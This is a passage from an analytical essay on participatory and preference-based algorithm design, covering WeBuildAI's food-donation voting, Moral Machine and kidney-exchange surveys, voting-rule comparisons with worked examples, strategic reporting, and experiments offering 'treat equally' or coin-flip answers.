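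The replay also lacks a comparison with an algorithm that engineers designed without stakeholders, so it cannot show that participation caused the improvement. Researchers have also pursued fairer food distribution without a vote. Alexandros Psomas, who worked on WeBuildAI, later helped to develop a system that automatically matches truckloads of food to food banks. The system, described in *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024), is designed to balance fairness against drivers' time. Stanford University (2026) reports that Daniela Saban and colleagues overhauled how Feeding America, a network of food banks, handles ad hoc donations.

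### What participants said about fairness and trust

The researchers had also hoped that taking part would win people's support for the rule. In the final interviews, all participants said the charity's openness to different groups made them see the algorithm and the charity as fairer and more trustworthy. Eight had become more positive or sympathetic towards the charity, some because they had found the decisions so difficult. Four felt more motivated to get involved.

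The staff also learned from the models that they disagreed about whether to favour mid-sized or large organisations. F2, another staff member, had expected volunteers to care most about travel time, but the volunteers' models varied widely. She wondered whether she had been hearing mainly from the volunteers who complained.

V6, a volunteer in her twenties, reacted differently. She cared most about poverty, income and access to food, and she saw that the staff's models gave these much less weight than hers did. She still called the algorithm fair because many people had built it, but she trusted the charity less because she concluded that its staff held different principles. She also doubted that everyone else had put as much effort into their models as she had. Showing people each other's priorities can therefore reduce trust when it reveals a disagreement.

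These interviews are weak evidence about how the wider community would react. The participants had volunteered for the project, and the study had no comparison group of people who had only received an explanation of the algorithm. One donor, D2, considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, whom most people affected by the charity's decisions would never meet.

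### Who was missing and who had power

Everyone in the study was white except for one Asian participant. Lee and colleagues say this reflects the volunteers and nonprofit staff of Pittsburgh, and that they wanted a small group for a first, detailed evaluation. They planned to recruit more people from minority groups later. Even if the sample resembles the city's volunteers, it may not represent the people who eat the food.

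Clients of the recipient organisations had no models. The researchers say this was mainly because clients usually don't know where the food comes from, and so lack experience of how the service works, and because the charity did not have their contact details. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. The lack of experience is a better reason for explaining the service to clients than for excluding them, and Lee and colleagues proposed an educational component for a future version. Clients also know things that require no knowledge of logistics, such as whether they can use the food they receive.

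The staff, whose decisions had produced the uneven distribution, received the largest share of the vote, nearly half. The researchers did not impose this split, and participants from every group supported it. But the split mattered because the staff gave travel time and the date of the last donation much more weight than the other attributes, while the other groups spread their weights more evenly. V6's concern was therefore about the priorities of the group with the largest share of the vote.

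In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) object to relying on preferences at all, and name WeBuildAI among the projects that do so. Their main example is San Francisco, where families ranked public schools and the school district used an algorithm to satisfy as many of their preferences as possible. The district had hoped for more diverse classrooms, but segregation got worse, and in 2018 the district voted to redesign the system. The rankings depended on how much time parents had for research, what their friends told them and whether they had a car. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated.

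This criticism applies only partly to WeBuildAI. The San Francisco parents were choosing for their own children, whereas the charity's stakeholders judged what would be best overall and weighed general factors, which Robertson and Salehi recommend as an alternative to ranking schools. Robertson and Salehi also accept that combining preferences can build trust when stakeholders have fairly equal power, and cite WeBuildAI in support. But a food pantry that depends on the charity's dispatchers for food has less power than they do.

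Another question is how much participants got to decide. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 projects that involved stakeholders in designing AI. It distinguishes four levels of involvement: consulting people, including them in discussion, collaborating with them, and letting them own the process. Most projects only consulted people. All 80 asked for views on the user interface, but only eight let stakeholders influence things like the model's type, features or objective. Of the 68 projects that gathered preferences or values, 57 did so only once. None let stakeholders reject AI altogether, though this is partly because the review covered only projects that set out to build it.

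By these standards, WeBuildAI gave its participants unusual influence. They met the researchers repeatedly, chose which model would represent them and decided how much each group's vote should count. However, the charity had already decided that it wanted an algorithm, and the researchers had decided that models would vote. The researchers asked for opinions on the Borda count, but three participants had trouble thinking of an alternative, and R2 accepted it partly for that reason. By contrast, *Participatory AI* (2025) describes a project, Wikinsert, whose participants rejected automation, which spared the developers from building features nobody wanted.

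Delgado and colleagues also criticise using models as stand-ins for people. Such a model records someone's views at one moment and can become outdated as those views change. V1's change of mind about size suggests this can happen even during the design process. Lee and colleagues considered letting people update their models at any time, which would help if participants kept coming back.

### What the charity used afterwards

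Min Kyung Lee and colleagues planned to deploy WeBuildAI, but there appears to be no published account of the charity using the voting algorithm in its daily work. Its dispatchers now use a simpler tool called Suggested Nonprofits, part of the Food Rescue Hero software platform. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, the tool grew out of research with Lee and Jonathan Lynn.

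Suggested Nonprofits first removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food. It then ranks organisations higher on the list if they are close to the donor or have not received food for a while. Food Rescue Hero mentions neither models of stakeholders nor a vote. As in WeBuildAI, the dispatcher chooses from the list.

The working tool matches the staff's priorities more closely than V6's. It ranks by distance and time since the last donation, which are similar to the two factors that the charity's staff weighted most heavily in 2019, and it leaves out the neighbourhood measures that mattered most to V6. Food Rescue Hero wanted to include food insecurity, but says that the available data have geographical gaps, so some organisations on its platform would have benefited less than others.

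The tool may nevertheless have spread the food more widely. Ridge reports in *People over algorithms*, an article for Food Rescue Hero, that deliveries to the quarter of sites receiving the fewest have doubled since the launch. That is encouraging, but the before-and-after figure has no comparison group. Sites that start with the fewest deliveries, some of them new or temporarily inactive, would tend to receive more later even without the tool.

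The charity does use some academic software. Since May 2025 it has used RescueLens, which sorts volunteers' comments and identifies donors and recipients that need attention. Raman, Tang and colleagues (*RescueLens*, 2025) developed it after interviewing the charity's organisers, one of whom said that 800 recipients and 500 donors were too many to keep up with.

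## How the choice of aggregation method changes who wins

In the food charity's algorithm, the winner could depend on how many votes each group held. It can also depend on how the computer combines people's views, even if everyone counts equally. In an invented case, three organisations could receive a donation, and they differ in need and closeness to the donor. A is needy but far away, B is close but not needy, and C does fairly well on both. Three voters care only about need and give it a weight of 1. Two care only about closeness and give it a weight of 4.

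| Option | Need | Closeness | Value to each need voter | Value to each closeness voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

All five voters follow the Thurstone-Mosteller model, so they sometimes choose the option they value less. A need voter values A above B by 1.0 and picks A with probability Φ(1.0), or 84%. A closeness voter values B above A by 4.0 and picks B more than 99.99% of the time.

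### One example, three winners

The voting paper's method averages the weights. The average weight for need is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 5 = 0.6, and for closeness it is (3 × 0 + 2 × 4) / 5 = 1.6. The options then score as follows:

- A: 0.6 × 1 + 1.6 × 0 = 0.60
- B: 0.6 × 0 + 1.6 × 1 = 1.60
- C: 0.6 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.6 = 1.32

B wins, although three of the five voters rank it last.

WeBuildAI's method ranks the options for each voter and applies the Borda count. The need voters' ranking is A, C, B, and the closeness voters' is B, C, A:

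- A: 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6 points
- B: 3 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 4 points
- C: 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5 points

This time A wins.

The kidney study's method pools all the answers and fits one set of Bradley-Terry scores. Suppose that every voter compares every pair equally often. Need voters then give 60% of the answers and closeness voters 40%:

| Comparison | Need voters | Closeness voters | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
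| A over B | Φ(1.0) = 0.841 | Φ(−4.0) = 0.000 | 0.505 |
| A over C | Φ(0.4) = 0.655 | Φ(−2.4) = 0.008 | 0.397 |
| B over C | Φ(−0.6) = 0.274 | Φ(1.6) = 0.945 | 0.543 |

Adding up each option's shares of wins against its two rivals gives these totals:

- A: 0.505 + 0.397 = 0.90
- B: 0.495 + 0.543 = 1.04
- C: 0.603 + 0.457 = 1.06

The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores reproduce these totals and rank the options in the same order. According to *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026), the two orders match whenever a larger gap in scores always means a higher chance of winning. The scores are about 1.00 for C, 0.97 for B and 0.81 for A, so C wins narrowly.

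The Moral Machine's AMCE does not determine a winner, because it only measures an attribute's average effect on choices. If a survey set needy organisations like A against close ones like B, as the Moral Machine set the young against the old, the AMCE would be 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01, which looks like indifference even though all five voters have a clear preference.

### Why the methods disagree

Averaging favours the closeness voters because their more consistent answers produce larger fitted weights. If their weight on closeness is m, the averaged scores are 0.6 for A, 0.4m for B and 0.36 + 0.24m for C. A wins if m is below 1, and C wins if m is between 1 and 2.25. B wins if m is above 2.25, which happens when the closeness voters choose B over A more than about 98.8% of the time. Any of the three can therefore win under averaging without any voter's ranking changing.

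People can be consistent without caring more than others, for example because they follow a simple rule or take longer over each question. Some people's views don't fit a weighted sum, like those of the WeBuildAI participants who favoured medium-sized organisations. The model may fit smaller weights to their answers, as it would if the answers were erratic. Averaging would then give these people less influence because of a limitation of the model.

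*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) describes a related problem, which it calls fanaticism. When people's utilities are added up, the strong opinions of a minority can dominate the total. The paper contrasts the sum with the Nash product, which multiplies utilities and is more averse to inequality. In the example, the product favours C, the only option with a value above zero for everyone. Multiplying one voter's weights by four would not change that result. But pairwise comparisons reveal only differences between values, so the researchers would have to decide what counts as zero.

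Ranking removes the advantage of consistent voters, since a first place is worth two points however large the lead. It also discards the fact that need voters pick C over A about 34% of the time but B over A only 16% of the time. Pooling keeps that information, so a compromise wins some comparisons even among people who prefer something else.

The Borda count can give either result, depending on how the ballots are made. WeBuildAI ranks options by their average value to each voter. For their test elections, Noothigattu and colleagues instead drew rankings at random from the voters' models. An option's expected points on such a ballot are the sum of its chances of beating each rival. In the example these totals are again 0.90, 1.04 and 1.06, so C wins.

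The swap-dominance theorem applies only after averaging, so it cannot settle the choice. With the averaged weights, it makes B an acceptable winner under plurality, the Borda count and Copeland's rule. But all three rules choose A when they are applied to the voters' own rankings.

### Which voting principles pooled scores satisfy

Pooling treats a group as if it were one person whose perception of value varies. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) call this a "leap of faith" in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, so they ask whether the fitted scores satisfy four principles from voting theory, whatever process produced the answers.

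The scores satisfy two of these properties, Pareto efficiency and monotonicity. Pareto efficiency means that if a beats b more often than it loses to b, and does better than b against every other option, then a cannot score below b. Monotonicity means that extra answers favouring a over b can only raise a's score relative to every other option, and can only lower b's. This gives people a reason to take part, because choosing an option can never worsen its position. Both results hold for the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller models when each option has its own score, as in the kidney study.

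Bradley-Terry scores fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires them to match the majority preferences whenever those form a ranking. In one of the researchers' examples, people choose a over b by 3 to 2, a over c by 3 to 2, and b over c by 10 to 1. The majorities rank the options a, b, c, but the Bradley-Terry model puts b first, with a score of 1.37 against 1.00 for a and 0.28 for c, because b's large win over c outweighs its narrow loss to a. The researchers drew random data sets in which three options had a clear majority ranking, and the model departed from that ranking in 16.6% of them. The rate for real surveys could be quite different, since people's answers are not spread evenly over every possible pattern.

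The other failure is of separability, which requires the combined answers to rank a above c whenever two groups' separate answers both do. Suppose doctors and patients answer separate surveys and both choose a over c by 6 to 4. The doctors also choose c over b by 100 to 1, and the patients choose b over a by 100 to 1. Each survey on its own ranks a above c, but the merged data rank c first, b second and a last. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia find this sensible, because the two lopsided results outweigh a mild preference. A hospital might still struggle to explain to both groups why it reversed a preference they shared.

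The researchers suggest that their positive results may justify pooling in projects such as WeBuildAI, because a single model can learn from everyone's answers and may be more accurate. In the invented case, pooling would move the donation from A to C. Similar questions arise in training language models. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers usually fit a random utility model to people's comparisons.

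### How much a minority wins under averaging

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study how averaging preferences affects a minority. They imagine two groups, with identical preferences within each group, and ask how often the minority's choice wins when the two groups disagree. They assume that every direction of difference between two options is equally common, so no particular trade-off comes up more often than another.

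A list of weights can be drawn as an arrow, and only its direction matters for choosing between options. If the two groups' arrows are an angle θ apart, the groups disagree in θ/180° of all cases. The average arrow lies between them, at some angle φ from the majority's. It goes against the majority in φ/180° of cases, and in all of these it sides with the minority. The minority's share of contested cases is therefore

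φ / θ.

Feffer and colleagues give every arrow a length of 1. Their formula then produces these shares:

| Angle between the groups | Share of all cases they contest | Won by a 40% minority | Won by a 20% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 39% | 18% |
| 90° | 50% | 37% | 16% |
| 120° | 67% | 34% | 12% |
| 150° | 83% | 26% | 6% |
| 170° | 94% | 11% | 2% |

Under averaging, the minority always wins less than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups move apart. When two arrows point in nearly opposite directions, they mostly cancel out, leaving the majority's surplus. If they are exactly opposed, the average points the same way as the majority's arrow and the minority wins nothing.

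This result is consistent with the invented case, where averaging picked the minority's favourite because the minority's arrow was four times as long as the majority's. The arrow of the need voters, who are the majority, is (1, 0), and the closeness voters' arrow is (0, 4). These are at right angles, and their weighted average (0.6, 1.6) is 69° from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins 69/90, or 77%, of contested cases. If both arrows had length 1, the average would be (0.6, 0.4), the angle would be 34°, and the minority would win 37%.

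The voting paper does not describe this rescaling, so Feffer and colleagues' result applies to its method only if both groups answer about equally consistently. Without rescaling, the method can favour either side. If the majority had been the more consistent group, with weights of (4, 0) against the minority's (0, 1), the minority would have won only about 11% of contested cases.

Rescaling is an obvious remedy, and in the food example it leaves A and C tied on 0.60, with B on 0.40. But the result can depend on how the weights are rescaled. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) use two ways of rescaling when they learn a person's weights, and point out that both describe the same preferences. The choice matters only when someone averages the weights of different people. A person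 who cares equally about need and closeness gets weights of 0.71 each if the arrow must have length 1, and 0.50 each if the weights must add up to 1. A person who cares about only one attribute gets a weight of 1 either way. Making the weights add up to 1 therefore gives less influence to people who care about several things.

### When people answer strategically

The analysis so far assumes that everyone answers honestly. Feffer and colleagues also treat the vote as a game in which each group reports whatever weights bring the average closest to its true preferences. Each group's reported weight vector must still have length 1.

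The majority has a decisive advantage in this game. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average point exactly where it wants. The minority can only turn the average away from the majority's report by a limited angle, at most

sin⁻¹(α / (1 − α)),

where α is the minority's share of the population. The limit is about 42° for a 40% minority and 14° for a 20% minority.

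In the food example with rescaled weights, the minority's best report is its honest one, (0, 1). The majority's best reply is about (0.75, −0.67). The average is then

0.6 × (0.75, −0.67) + 0.4 × (0, 1) ≈ (0.45, 0),

which counts only need. The need voters don't mind whether an organisation is close, but they pretend that closeness counts against it in order to cancel out the minority's vote. The minority's share of contested cases falls from 37% to zero.

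This pair of reports is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither group could do better by changing only its own report. Whenever the game has an equilibrium in which neither group randomises, the majority wins every contested case. If the groups are too strongly opposed (an angle of about 138° or more for a 40% minority), no such equilibrium exists, because one group or the other could always do better by changing its report.

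Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group could answer strategically without coordinating, as long as they knew the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups, which is a lot to know. Visitors to the Moral Machine answered a few dilemmas on a website and had little reason to think their answers would control a car. Strategic answering is a more realistic worry in a small organisation whose members know each other and will live with the result. It also requires less knowledge if nobody rescales the weights, because people can then gain influence just by following a rigid rule in every answer.

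Voters can also manipulate the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. In the food example, A wins with six points if everyone votes honestly. If the two closeness voters falsely report C, B, A, then C wins with seven points, which they prefer to A winning. The need voters can prevent this by reporting A, B, C. But then the closeness voters can return to their honest ranking, and B wins by seven points to six.

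### Lotteries, medians and angles

Random dictatorship picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, since a false report only matters when it is the one chosen. On average, the minority wins contested cases in proportion to its size. In the food example, A has a 60% chance of winning and B 40%, but C can never win because it is nobody's first choice. Feffer and colleagues repeat an old objection from economics, that such a lottery leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone who isn't picked. If the system draws only once and applies that person's views to every later decision, the minority may never win.

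*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) uses repeated draws in a method similar to this lottery. It replaces the original kidney study's fixed scores with a model that economists use to study consumer demand, fitted to the same 289 people's answers. The model assumes that people's weights for age, drinking and cancer follow a normal distribution, and estimates the average weights and how they vary. Because it keeps each respondent's 28 answers together, it can distinguish people who consistently disagree with each other from people who are all unsure, which a pooled model can't.

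Each time a pair joins the exchange, the software draws a new set of weights from this distribution. It uses them to value every donation the pair's donor could make, although the draw does not represent that donor's own opinions. It also rescales each draw's values to run from 0 to 1, which limits how far a draw with large weights can dominate. As in the original study, these values only break ties.

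Freedman compared three versions of the software, with 50 simulations of five years each. To measure how well a match satisfied people's preferences, Freedman looked up the recipient's place in the ranking that the relevant draw implied, from 1 for the most preferred of the eight patient types to 8 for the least:

| Version | Median of the average ranks |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 4.06 |
| Fixed pooled scores | 3.66 |
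| Weights drawn from the distribution | 3.24 |

All three versions matched about 62% of patients. Under the fixed scores, the top type of patient almost always got a match, while the drawn weights spread matches more evenly across types.

The comparison of ranks is biased towards the new method, because the software optimises for the same draws that Freedman then uses to judge it, while the version with fixed scores doesn't use them. The more informative result is that random weights let unpopular types of patient win some ties without reducing the number of transplants. But two patients with the same description can receive different priority because of a random draw, which one of them may find hard to accept.

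The coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle weight for each attribute separately, protects against exaggeration without a lottery. For need, the five voters' weights are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a median of 1. For closeness, they are 0, 0, 0, 4 and 4, with a median of 0. The combined weights are (1, 0), so A wins, and it would still win if the closeness voters raised their weights to 400. But with two groups like these, the majority wins every contested case even when everyone is honest. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adapts the method to weights learned from people's comparisons and shows that the adapted version is approximately strategyproof, meaning that people can gain only a limited amount by lying.

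Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, found a fixed rule that treats minorities more proportionally. Their angular mean is the direction that minimises the squared angles to the voters' arrows, with each group counted according to its size. For two groups, this means minimising

(1 − α)·φ² + α·(θ − φ)²,

which gives φ = α·θ. The minority's share of contested cases, φ/θ, is then exactly α. In the food example, the angular mean lies 36° from the majority's arrow. Its weights are about (0.81, 0.59), which give A 0.81, B 0.59 and C 0.84, so C wins.

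With more than two groups, Baharav and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. Over the long run, a group that makes up 20% of the population, for example, will agree with the resulting rankings on at least 20% of all pairs of options. Because these include pairs on which everyone agrees, the guarantee is easier to meet than one that promises each group a fair share of the contested pairs. In the food example with rescaled weights, the 40% minority already agrees with the ordinary average on 69% of all pairs but wins only 37% of the contested ones. The guarantee assumes the same even spread of trade-offs as the analysis by Feffer and colleagues, and it does not protect against strategic answers.

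### How often the method matters in real data

The invented voters disagree far more sharply than the people in the actual projects seem to. Baharav and colleagues compared the angular mean, the ordinary average, the Borda count and two other rules on three sets of real preferences, including those from the Moral Machine and WeBuildAI. The voters' weights were fairly similar, and every rule easily met the standard of proportionality. The similarity may also help explain why averaging agreed so often with a Borda election in the voting paper's test.

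*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found a similar result with simulated juries of 30 people, who chose between responses to a question. When all the jurors came from one cohort with similar moral values, four voting rules picked the same response in seven of nine cases. The choice of rule may matter more for mixed juries.

Participants' weights could be similar partly because of who took part. The Moral Machine attracted mostly young men, and WeBuildAI recruited people who already supported the same charity. When Baharav and colleagues selected subsets of the data with more disagreement, the angular mean treated minorities much more proportionally than the ordinary average did, and often more so than the Borda count. A voting rule that can adjust to each new set of options did even better because it doesn't have to apply the same weights every time, but nobody can state in advance how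 much each attribute will count.

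## Experiments that offered respondents other answers

All of these aggregation methods start from questions with only two answers. Someone who thinks a car should ignore people's sex still has to choose between the man and the woman, and the researchers record that choice as a preference. To see how much this format affects the results, other researchers added a third answer and counted how many people chose it.

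### Treating both groups equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, replaced the Moral Machine's pictures with eight written questions about how to program cars, one for each of its attributes except species. They randomly assigned 1,129 people to choose between two answers, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. Another 1,223 could also answer that cars should treat the lives of both groups equally. The samples roughly matched the British and American populations by age, sex and ethnicity, although they dropped about a fifth of the participants for failing attention checks.

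The group with two answers showed the same preferences as the Moral Machine's visitors. For instance, 87.7% would save women rather than men. In the group with three answers, 97.9% wanted cars to treat men and women equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every attribute except number.

*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) gives the figures for age from the study's supplementary tables. When offered two answers, 96.1% of respondents would save the children. When equal treatment was added as a third answer, 77.3% chose it and 22.2% would save the children. Respondents were assigned at random to one version, so the two groups should hold similar views. At least 73% of people must therefore choose equal treatment when it is offered but pick the children when it is not.

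One weakness of this study is that the third answer was the only one that did not mention killing. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features:

| Attribute | First study: treat equally | Second study: reworded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Fitness | most common answer | 88.8% |
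| Social status | most common answer | 84.7% |
| Age | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Crossing legally | most common answer | at most 46.9% |
| Number | 39.7% | 17.9% |

The figures for group size are hard to interpret, because someone who counts every life equally has a good reason to save the larger group. In the second sample, 53.1% wanted to spare the people obeying the law.

In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk. The other also considered personal features such as age, sex and status. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the first car.

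### The Moral Machine team's reply

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, published alongside the criticism, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accept that the way researchers measure preferences can affect the results. They concede that visitors to the Moral Machine had no way to say that age should not matter, but argue that visitors could have ignored age by choosing on other grounds, such as whether the car had to swerve. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have vanished. This argument shows that the preference for the young is not just a product of the format, though it does not show that people want cars to act on that preference.

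Awad and colleagues also defend their survey as a way to weigh moral priorities against each other, and a comparison of the two studies supports them. When Bigman and Gray's respondents had to choose between two answers, they favoured women by 87.7% to 12.3%, a gap of 0.75, while the Moral Machine's AMCE for sex is only 0.12. Even a slight preference can decide the answer when a question mentions only sex.

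Their main objection is to the wording of the new studies. They argue that "treat equally" sounds pleasant, but that it would be equally accurate to say the car "should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". The second study's more neutral wording had already lowered the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

Awad and colleagues then report unpublished data from their own website. After 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each attribute, and set how much each should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, most settings still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For sex, fitness, pedestrians and staying on course, the most common setting was the midpoint. The same was true of social status, although visitors'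 choices in the dilemmas had favoured high-status characters. The researchers suggest that those choices reveal an implicit bias that people would not want a car to act on.

Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices. In their 2024 chapter, Paulo and colleagues suspect that some visitors left the sliders near that point because they did not want to contradict themselves. This would exaggerate the agreement between visitors' slider settings and their choices in the dilemmas, but it makes the result for status more convincing, since visitors had to move the sliders away from their earlier answers to produce it.

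Bigman and Gray are therefore right about sex, fitness and status, since respondents favoured equal treatment even in the data from Awad and colleagues' reply. Awad and colleagues are right that most people want to save the larger group, and there is some support for their position on legality. Age remains in dispute because the majority answer depends on how the question is asked.

### Ignoring age and still having to choose

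A person can consistently choose to save a child over an elderly man in a particular crash and also want the car to ignore age. Ignoring age rules out one reason for the car's decision, but the car must still hit someone. The person might, for example, prefer that the child survive while believing that no manufacturer should rank people by age.

In their 2025 experiment, Paulo and colleagues build on this distinction. They replace "equality" with the philosopher Bernard Gert's concept of impartiality, in which a choice is impartial if a certain kind of consideration has no influence on it. A car that disregards such considerations still needs a further rule to determine where it drives. Suppose a woman is in the car's path and swerving would kill a man. The car could stay on course or choose at random. Both rules ignore sex, but staying on course kills the woman, while choosing at random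 gives both people an equal chance of survival.

The researchers asked 102 people about three dilemmas: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. Each dilemma came in three versions, each with a different impartial option as the third answer. The car could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim from one crash to the next. Averaged over the dilemmas, 76% chose the impartial answer when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant a random choice and 61% when it meant alternating. Answers varied more between dilemmas, with 90% choosing impartiality for sex, 74% for status and 41% for age, averaged over the three rules.

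So a majority wanted to save the young once the impartial answer stated what the car would do. Paulo and colleagues think the wording may explain why their results differ from Bigman and Gray's. Their sample is also much smaller and does not represent a national population, so the exact figure of 41% deserves little weight.

People may accept a random choice even when it hurts more people on average. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) tested this with real money in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*. Students did a tedious task that earned them €8.70 on average. Some then had to cancel the earnings of either one person or two other people, or let a computer choose between these outcomes with equal odds. The random option cancels 1.5 people's earnings on average, so anyone who only wants to minimise harm should cancel one person's earnings. Of the 50 students who decided, 48% did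 that and 46% left the choice to the computer.

When the choice was hypothetical, 56% of 52 deciders cancelled one person's earnings and 35% chose the draw. These groups are too small to show that real money caused the difference. The deciders knew they would learn the outcome, so they could not use the draw to avoid finding out whom they had hurt. In a follow-up, Bodenschatz and colleagues asked 72 other students to rate how moral each option was. Half gave the random draw the highest rating, slightly more than favoured cancelling one person's earnings. So for many people, wanting to randomise seems to be a moral position, not just a way to avoid the question.

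### A coin toss between kidney patients

The original kidney survey forced respondents to choose even when they thought two patients had an equal claim. Several members of the Duke team, with colleagues at the universities of Maryland and Oregon, removed that restriction in *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020). They described patients by age, daily drinks before diagnosis and number of dependent children. In a pilot study, 60 people had to choose one patient in each of 15 pairs, while 62 others could also answer "flip a coin".

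The second group chose the coin 275 times in 930 answers, or 30% of the time. The share ranged from 11% to 56% across pairs. In the pair with the most coin flips, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose favoured the same patient, which looks like near-consensus. With the coin available, only 22 of 62 chose that patient, 5 chose the other and 35 flipped.

Researchers might hope to handle coin flips with a simple rule, such as discarding them or counting each as half a vote for either patient. The pilot study tested both. The percentages below are the shares of votes for the more popular patient in each pair:

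| How the votes are counted | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| No coin on offer | 83.4% |
| Coin on offer, flips discarded | 88.7% |
| Coin on offer, flips counted as half-votes | 77.3% |

McElfresh and colleagues reject both rules because neither reproduces the result when people had to choose a patient. To match it, about 71% of the coin flips would have to go to the more popular patient. Many people who chose the coin therefore probably leaned toward one patient but did not want to act on it. The statistical test overstates the certainty somewhat if it treats 15 answers from one person as independent. Still, the same patient was ahead in both groups for all 15 pairs, so offering the coin changed only the margins.

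### Why people choose the coin

A larger study compared explanations for indecision. It gave 132 people 40 random pairs each and the option of a coin, and gave the same pairs without the coin to another 132. As in the voting paper, a patient's value to the respondent is a weighted sum of attributes. In one of the researchers' models, people flip a coin when two patients are close in value. If one patient leads by d, the probability of a flip is

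P(coin) = e^λ / (e^λ + e^d + e^−d),

where λ measures how readily that person resorts to the coin. With λ = 1, the person flips 58% of the time between patients of equal value and 27% of the time if one leads by 2.

After leaving out 26 people who never chose the coin, the researchers fitted each model to half of a person's answers and tested it on the other half. These are the results for the remaining 106:

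| When the model expects a coin flip | People it fitted best |
|---|---|
| The patients are close in value | 29 |
| Both patients have a high value | 22 |
| The patients are far apart in value | 11 |
| Both patients have a low value | 8 |
| Neither patient is better on every attribute | 0 |

A small neural network, which does not explain the flips, fitted best for 30 people, a standard choice model fitted best for five, and random guessing fitted best for one. For the median person, the neural network did worse than guessing, probably because 20 answers were too few to train it. The differences between the other models were modest. For the median person, the high-value model assigned a typical probability of about 44% to each answer the person gave, compared with 41% for the standard model and 33% for guessing.

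Respondents seem to flip a coin for different reasons, and the differences could affect policy. Someone who does so because the patients seem nearly equal might accept a small medical advantage as a tie-breaker, while someone who thinks both patients deserve the kidney might object to any tie-breaker except chance. McElfresh and colleagues are surprised that some people seem to flip a coin when one patient is far ahead, and they admit that their modelling assumptions may be wrong.

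Using language models in place of respondents can hide this indecision. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues let models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, choose a coin flip, but the models rarely did. The researchers also tried other alternatives to choosing a patient, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information". The wording affected some models, but indecision remained rare.

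The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 human answers. The trained models did choose to flip a coin, but more than 60% of their flips came on questions where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the human flips. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that such training can make a model express indecision without teaching it when people are undecided.

### Objections that a third answer cannot record

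The option to flip a coin helps respondents who don't want to choose between two patients, but not those who object to the whole scheme. Robertson and Salehi argue that preference-based systems assume that people have fixed preferences over the available options, that these preferences capture everything relevant about their values and needs, and that some combination of them is best for the group. In San Francisco, for example, the African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good school programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources, so that children would not have to leave their communities. A family could not express that by ranking the existing schools.

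The same problem affects the kidney survey's question about a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank and a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had skin cancer. Suppose a respondent thinks drinking should never affect a patient's priority. Choosing the older patient would look like support for penalising drinkers, and choosing the younger one would look like a preference for youth. Given the option of a coin flip, the respondent could decline to rank the two, but still couldn't ask the researchers to remove drinking from the descriptions. The team's first survey let people name attributes that policy should ignore, but the few who named behaviour that affects health were far outnumbered.

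WeBuildAI's choice between a nearby organisation in a middle-income area and a distant one in a poor area raises the same difficulty. Someone might want to split the donation, or think that the charity should look for donors closer to poor neighbourhoods. Whichever organisation they picked, their choice would be used to estimate how they weigh driving time against poverty. The participants were thinking aloud, so the researchers had a chance to hear such objections, but the fitted weights could not represent them.

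Robertson and Salehi recommend public deliberation about which factors a system should use, and other ways for people to state their needs. This would take more time than a survey, and they warn that participation is already a greater burden for some families than others. They suggest short, accessible formats and help with transport and childcare.

### How to read each project's numbers

The Moral Machine's effects for sex, fitness and status show which way people lean when they must choose. They are poor evidence of what people want a car to do, since most people reject these criteria when offered another answer. The preference for larger groups is better evidence of what people want. The AMCE of 0.49 for age reflects a real leaning towards the young, but the share of people who want cars to act on it ranges from about 22% to 59% across the studies, depending on which third answer the study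 offered.

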